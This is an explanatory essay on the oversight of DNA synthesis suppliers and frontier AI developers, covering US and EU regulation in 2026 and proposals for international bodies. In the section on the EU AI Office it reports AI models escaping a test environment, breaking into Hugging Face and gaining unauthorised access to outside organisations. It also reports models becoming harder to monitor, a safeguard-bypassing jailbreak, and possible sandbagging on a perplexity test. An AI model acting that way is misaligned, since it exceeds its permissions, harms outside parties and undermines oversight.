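The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and even an inspectorate as large as the OPCW's could not visit thousands of laboratories often. But many laboratories buy their DNA from commercial suppliers, which are fewer and easier to find. A researcher who wants a gene sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA from chemicals and ships it. Nearly all of this trade serves ordinary research and drug development, but someone could also order the genetic material of a pathogen they would never be allowed to have. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made poliovirus from purchased DNA, without using any live virus.

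*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide. At the OPCW's rate of 200 industry inspections a year, inspectors could visit each supplier every three or four years, but no international body does this. Instead, many suppliers screen their own customers and orders. They check the transaction, so nobody has to enter the customer's laboratory.

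### How a supplier checks an order

The company first confirms who the customer is. Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known genes, including those of regulated pathogens. If the software finds no worrying match, the company fills the order. Otherwise a specialist reviews the match and approves the order, refuses it or asks for more information.

Customers who want DNA from a dangerous pathogen must show that they belong to a genuine institution and have a legitimate use for it. If a university group says it is developing a vaccine, for example, the supplier might check with the university's biosafety officer. The supplier keeps a record, and in the United States it can report a suspicious order to the FBI.

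Screening at the supplier avoids much of the dispute over trade secrets that divided drug companies from supporters of the 2001 protocol. Customers already disclose the sequence when they order it, and no foreign inspector sees their production lines. If an outside service does the screening, encryption can hide the order from that service. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a free system, SecureDNA, that compares orders with its database while both are encrypted.

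The drawback is that the supplier sees only the order, not what else the laboratory has in its freezers or what the staff do with the DNA.

### A consortium whose members are companies

In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on security practices and influence regulation. A 2004 American law had made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make the smallpox virus without permission, and it defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the vaccine. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

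The next dispute was about cost. A group of German suppliers drafted a code that required human experts to examine each order's closest match. In 2009 two of the largest companies, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a prepared list. Critics objected that many firms already had better screening, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. That November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with rules very similar to the German code.

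The consortium's founders produced 80% of all synthetic genes, according to the trade magazine GEN. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, says it has most of the world's capacity. Screening looks much less common when measured by number of firms instead of output. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the roughly 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but a customer with bad intentions needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

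The IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol, last updated in September 2024, commits members to screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws. Members must keep every screening result for at least eight years, and they may not sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller unless they know who the final user is.

Almost nobody checks whether companies do all this. A company must show that it can screen orders before it joins the consortium, but the consortium did not require retesting afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). American nuclear utilities, by comparison, regularly review each other's plants. In one test cited by Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested, sent a fictitious organisation the kind of genetic material that screening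 is meant to stop. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a company's screening works.

### A foundation in Geneva

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched during the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, tries to spread screening to suppliers outside the consortium. NTI, the American non-profit that set it up, argued in *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science (IBBIS)* that governments had not managed to oversee the life sciences adequately.

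IBBIS is an independent non-profit foundation under Swiss law, so it has a board but no members or shareholders, and a public authority supervises how it uses its money. Governments and companies can work with IBBIS, but they don't have the votes that states have in the IAEA or that suppliers have in their own consortium.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists about ten staff and a $3 million launch grant from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate part of their wealth. The grant is larger than the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly cost, and the staff is more than twice the size of the convention's support unit.

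IBBIS's main product is the Common Mechanism, free screening software for suppliers that can't afford to build their own. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it, and IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that no one country appears to control it. The foundation also brings suppliers together to agree on technical standards, maps the industry, and has argued for screening rules in the European Union. But it cannot license, inspect or fine anyone, so only a government or a customer can penalize a supplier that ignores it.

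### From promises to rules

Governments already had one compulsory tool in export controls, which in more than 50 countries can make a supplier liable for shipping dangerous sequences abroad without a licence. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* calls these controls the main means of enforcement in most places. They do little about domestic sales.

In 2006 an advisory board recommended that the US government require the researchers it funds to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The government instead published voluntary guidance in 2010. It did not act on the recommendation until April 2024, when the Biden White House issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers would have to declare that they met the framework's standards, and the requirement to buy from them was due to take effect on 26 April 2025.

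By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the framework. On 5 May 2025 he signed another order, which called for a revised or new framework within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The new policy relies much less on suppliers' assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems. Approved suppliers must screen their orders with one of these systems, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The health and agriculture departments will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Researchers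 who buy elsewhere can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

Most of the other measures are still proposals or advice:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Replaced |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Federally funded researchers and their suppliers | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
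| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Private market as well | Not passed |
| EU Biotech Act | All firms that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
| UK screening guidance, 2024 | Suppliers and users in the UK | Published, voluntary |

The Senate bill, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, has a bipartisan counterpart in the House, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Such a law would cover every supplier selling to American customers, regardless of who funds the research, and would be harder for a later president to undo.

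The European proposal of December 2025 goes furthest. Member states would have to audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). National authorities would enforce the rules, so the proposal would not create another body like Euratom. Britain's guidance recommends similar checks, but suppliers face no penalty for skipping them, and research grants do not require them.

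### The supplier who doesn't check

Screening requires expert staff, whose time makes up a growing share of the price because DNA has become much cheaper. A supplier without these experts can charge less and deliver faster, and may also attract customers whom other companies would question.

The new American policy changes this calculation for suppliers that want federally funded customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies will need the same approval as American ones to sell to federal grantees. The effect is similar to the chemical treaty's ban on trade with non-members. Customers can already have some influence where governments have done little. China, for example, has no national screening policy, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the IGSC.

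A firm that sells only to private buyers has no such reason to pay for screening. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

The big suppliers want the law to require every supplier to screen orders. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that compulsory rules would protect responsible companies, because firms that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market.

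Companies that ask for regulation usually expect to benefit from it. Mehta and Hopkins support compulsory screening, but they warn that large suppliers can absorb its costs more easily and that rules could entrench them. Free software and public standards would help smaller firms keep up. The suppliers' own protocol has sometimes been stricter than the government's. For example, the 2024 framework required suppliers to keep records for only three years, when the IGSC already required eight.

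I worry more about who pays for the standards. Suppliers fund their own screening and write the consortium's protocol, while philanthropists provide much of the money for free tools and for IBBIS. Donors can lose interest, and the first suppliers' consortium shows how quickly voluntary work can stop. Moving the tests to NIST should make them more independent of the industry, but the policy makes the agency's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is certain, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

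### When the laboratory makes its own DNA

Benchtop synthesisers threaten supplier screening because they let researchers make DNA in their own laboratories without ordering it from a company. Oversight would again have to cover individual laboratories, and there are too many for anyone to visit them all.

The American policy tries to build the screening that DNA suppliers do into the synthesiser itself. Grantees will have to buy synthesisers from approved suppliers, and new machines must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Limited offline use will be allowed under conditions that NIST verifies. The EU proposal would also require screening functions in benchtop devices. Both approaches move the point of control from the companies that sell DNA to the companies that sell the machines.

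A manufacturer has less control than a DNA supplier, because it sells the machine once and the owner may use it for years or pass it on. When the US government consulted on its earlier guidance, several respondents said that manufacturers would have to track each machine throughout its life. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the new policy does not cover the many machines already in use, as 王 reports. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to.

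### Where supply choke points stop working

Oversight through suppliers works best when buyers can't easily make the product themselves and have few places to buy it. AI chips meet these conditions better than DNA does, since far fewer companies make them. But a seller can learn much more about the buyer's purpose from a DNA order than from a chip order. A sequence from a known pathogen gives the seller a reason to ask questions, whereas the same chip can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

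That advantage may shrink as AI tools help people design sequences unlike any in the databases. Mehta and Hopkins therefore want standards based on what a sequence can do as well as whether it appears on a list, and NIST has been developing tests for this. They also warn that mistrust between the United States and China can keep the two from sharing warnings about suspicious customers. An international body with no right to enter laboratories could still help by setting a common standard, testing suppliers and passing warnings between countries.

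Screening would still miss anyone who doesn't need to order DNA. A laboratory may already have the pathogen, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. A government can also make its own DNA, or order a domestic supplier to fill a request and keep it secret. Screening might stop a lone buyer using an invented company name, but it would have done little to hinder a state programme like Biopreparat.

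## How the United States and the European Union oversee private AI developers

So few companies build the most capable AI models that a regulator can deal with each one individually, whereas DNA screening has to reach some 700 suppliers. The European Union has a binding law and an office to enforce it, but nearly all the leading developers are foreign. Most of them are in the United States, which has relied mainly on voluntary agreements, apart from an emergency order in June 2026 that took two leading models offline worldwide.

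### What the EU can demand of a developer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission, providers must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, as the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

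The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

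The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Withholding information or access can also lead to a fine. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

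Like Euratom's inspectors, the AI Office deals directly with companies rather than through their governments. Euratom's inspectors can enter a nuclear plant, but the rules on general-purpose models only let the Office examine a model through the developer's interface or ask for its source code. The Office can hire independent experts to help.

By contrast, the Act relies mostly on national authorities to oversee the much larger number of businesses that use AI in sensitive areas, such as recruitment. Many governments are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euratom makes a similar distinction when it lets national authorities report on behalf of very small holders of nuclear material.

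Taxpayers pay for the EU's AI Office because the AI Act imposes no general levy on developers. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, so a levy on a few rich AI companies would have a precedent.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the Office, describes its approach until then as very cooperative.

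By August the Office had specific incidents to ask about. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

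Both companies had volunteered documents about these incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

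Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it regulates models placed on the European market, and a model can do damage during a developer's own tests, before anyone in Europe can buy it. If so, the gap is serious. A company could also keep a model off the European market to avoid the rules, but the model could still break into a European computer.

The Commission's publicly disclosed enforcement consists of asking questions. It calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool, and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and withdrawals if necessary. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers'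 own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

The European Commission's AI Office needs staff to check on AI developers. It has more than 140, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The American nuclear industry's peer-review body has more than twice as many staff as the Office, though reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

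### The American order on early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. An earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days of access to their models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House abruptly postponed the signing of a nearly identical order after inviting AI executives to attend.

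The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers for up to 30 days of early access. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the two choose together. The order says that nothing in its section on this process authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

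The Trump administration finalised the details of its AI framework in early August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In a coalition letter in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release the framework.

The secrecy makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to do the assessments. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess.

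### Eighteen days in June

The government resorted to compulsion ten days after the voluntary approach began. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban included its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

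The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also builds its own AI models.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the product back on sale, and no official account of the government's evidence is public. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.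 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

The legal basis for the ban was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

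The harder problem was whether using a chatbot is an export. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

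The government's best reply is that foreign companies can extract some of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the rules on these domestic "exports" exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can work out its source code with enough effort. The possibility of extraction alone is therefore a weak argument. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

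In the meantime, the government got much of what it wanted. Anthropic promised earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. The government reportedly approved a wide launch on 8 July.

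*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a company that has watched a rival lose its main product cannot realistically refuse a voluntary request. The two cases support this, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Whether or not the arrangement is called licensing, developers cannot look up the standard they have to meet.

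Politics may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect personal animosity, but his case for a proper review agency doesn't depend on it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

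### A regulator modelled on Wall Street's

By mid-July the heads of several AI companies wanted more predictable oversight. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

FINRA is the best-known example of a self-regulatory organisation. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, which depend partly on each firm's revenue and staff. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. Industry representatives sit on the board, but governors from outside the industry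 must outnumber them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes. This supervision is partly a legal necessity. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision on whether a company stays in business.

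In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests that developers at first voluntarily submit models to a testing body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rules could also apply to foreign and open-weight models, but would exempt start-ups and universities whose models were behind the frontier. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

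Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk, whose companies the plan would cover, all praised the idea, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The article also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draw up a similar plan, for a body that would report to the SEC.

Fortune (2026) explains the seemingly odd choice of the SEC to supervise AI by calling it the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. It is not quite the only one, since Congress has given other agencies similar roles in futures trading and electricity supply. In each case Congress passed a law for that industry, so compulsory membership of an AI body would almost certainly need a new law, though the president could set up a voluntary body without one.

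US officials circulated a draft executive order to create a voluntary self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks them to establish:

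- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- a committee of independent board members who receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems

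The arrangement resembles the way a bank manages financial risk, and every layer reports inside the company. Outsiders may never see the results, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the accord also carries no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

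The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows for later laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The meetings might become a useful habit, as peer review did for American nuclear utilities. But those utilities also had a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that read the peer-review reports.

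Some regulators have placed requirements on the users of AI instead of its developers. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the eurozone's largest banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. Bank supervisors can already inspect and penalize banks, but they can only protect the targets of these attacks and have no authority over the AI models used in them.

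In early December 2026, the two governments' powers over frontier developers compare as follows:

| | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can demand it and fine those who refuse | Voluntary under the June order |
| Testing | Can demand access, but release needs no approval | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary |
| Withdrawing a model | Can order it in serious cases | Did so in June through export controls, on doubtful legal grounds |
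| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None specific to frontier models |
| Funding | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, with staff and computing power promised by Anthropic |

American states have gone further than the federal government. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

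Congress could change federal oversight. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year would cost at most about $91 million, far below the EU's maximum for a large developer. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A new version may have better prospects because Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

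### Can companies pay their own examiners?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who had seen Hassabis's plan and reports of Bessent's, worry about regulatory capture in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Their concern is with details that the proposals leave open, not with the FINRA model itself. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi advised the government's standards institute on AI, so both know the agencies that would be involved.

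One concern is that AI companies would pay their own evaluator, an arrangement that has been compared to the one credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, and many securities with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. The majority of outsiders on FINRA's board is meant to prevent such conflicts of interest, but a governor who counts as a member of the public can have them too, and the board's priorities can drift over time.

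Outside evaluators now see a model only if its developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may be refused access to the next model. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator would have to borrow staff from the industry or hire people who may hope to return to it.

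The usual reply is that nobody else can do the job. Hassabis argues that a standards body would need substantial funding for computing power and first-rate staff, and that industry would probably have to provide most of it. The June episode gives this some support. Before Fable 5's launch, government agencies and outside firms had spent a combined total of thousands of hours helping Anthropic test its safeguards, yet researchers at Amazon made the finding that alarmed the government. Nguyen et al. would agree in part.

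 They accept that industry can supply most of the money and staff, but not a neutral party to design the system.

The plan splits the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a public mission would carry out the evaluations, for example RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, together with a civil rights group. Companies would commit funds and access, including access to models they use only internally, for several years at a time so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the funds or the access. The plan doesn't identify who would provide the outside money, which is a large omission.

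Industry funding is less of a problem if companies can't withhold it. American nuclear operators cover most of their regulator's costs through compulsory fees, which they owe whatever its inspectors find. But an AI body would depend more on each company than FINRA does, because there are few AI developers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If five developers shared an AI body's costs equally, each would provide 20% of its budget. The United States provides about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, and its late payments have helped push that agency into a cash crisis.

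The EU legally requires AI developers to give regulators access, and it funds oversight through taxes. It hasn't solved the shortage of experts, and tax funding may make that worse if public salaries can't compete with private ones.

Rasser argues that the risk of capture is a reason to create a review agency. In June, no such agency existed, and the government acted on one company's unverified claims about another's product. He thinks this was already capture, and that an agency with its own legal powers and safeguards would be harder to influence than officials who take calls from chief executives.

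An agency could also serve the president instead of the public. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and gives it early access to the best models. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria. Foreign governments may also be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry funds. Nguyen and colleagues expect this of Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo, and propose reserving seats for allied governments.

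### Who chooses the yardstick?

Developers have also taken the lead in proposing how governments should oversee them. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, according to Khan (2026). Later that month, Amodei suggested a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft, SiliconANGLE reports. Hassabis followed with a proposal in July. Some developers are also helping to decide what to measure.

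After the June shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak partly on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker AI models. By Anthropic's own account, those models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, so the jailbreak that led to the shutdown would have scored low on that criterion.

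Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as frontier if it scored above certain thresholds on the standards body's benchmarks. At first, developers would help design the tests. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

A simpler yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every word that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then:

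perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable in other ways. Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate.

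But perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Developers now also improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A legal limit on perplexity could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model's perplexity also depends on which text it is tested on, and a developer might train a model to do worse on that text.

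Outsiders are badly placed to choose between ways of measuring AI models, because an independent test would need the unreleased models that the companies hold. Every developer also has an interest in a measure that makes its own models look less powerful. The chemical industry, too, helped write the rules it would live under, but governments tested those rules in working plants before they signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, so a company can't avoid it by switching from one to the other, but the EU still depends on developers to count the operations.

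## Proposals for an international AI body that must reach private companies

The EU can fine an AI developer only if it does business in Europe. The US government switched off two models worldwide with a letter to one company. Several researchers have proposed an international body to oversee developers more consistently. They disagree mainly about whether the body should leave oversight of companies to their governments, inspect companies directly or admit them as participants.

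### Auditing governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would audit each state's regulation of AI and certify the states that met agreed minimum standards. Under this scheme, known as jurisdictional certification, states would go on licensing and punishing their own companies, and the organization would not normally deal with developers. The team, which included two Microsoft employees, borrowed the scheme from shipping, banking and aviation.

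The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits governments rather than airlines. It checks a country's aviation laws, how it licenses airlines and whether its regulator resolves safety problems, then publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines itself, but other governments can act against them. The US Federal Aviation Administration judges foreign regulators by ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. China and the EU have related rules.

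In 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in the way Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, ICAO issued a public warning in June, and in December the FAA barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, after Thailand had set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, but the FAA kept its restriction until 2025.

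In the AI version, members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that every certified state has them in its own law. Governments usually hesitate to punish an offender because each hopes another will do it. Under this proposal the bans would apply by default, and a government would have to change the rules to spare an offender. If one large market left, however, the others might drop the condition too.

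The standards could require each state to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country without its own specialists could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

The main reason for keeping international staff away from the leading developers is to protect the developers' secrets. Anyone who examines a frontier model thoroughly may learn how the company built it, and some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how. Under certification, only American officials would see OpenAI's methods and only Chinese officials would see DeepSeek's. The organisation might still need some secret information. For example, it would need to know how efficient the best training methods had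 become to set a sensible computing threshold.

The evidence that certification works is encouraging but weak. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. They also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' anti-money-laundering rules. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but nobody can measure money laundering well enough to tell whether it has declined.

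Certification also relies on national regulators, which companies can capture. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's audits had not prevented this. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did. An AI organisation would have the same problem on a larger scale, because American regulators would be responsible for most of the companies that matter. In aviation, the audits also get much of their force from the threat of losing access to the American market. If American regulators fell short, other countries would have to threaten to close their own markets.

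### Inspecting companies, with chips as the penalty

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, with states as its members. It would send inspectors to companies, set safety standards, monitor developers and large data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI.

The agency would first check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Later it could monitor data centres remotely by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip secretly running a training job would respond too late. The agency would learn nothing about the content of the work. On-site inspections would come last, and inspectors might check only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

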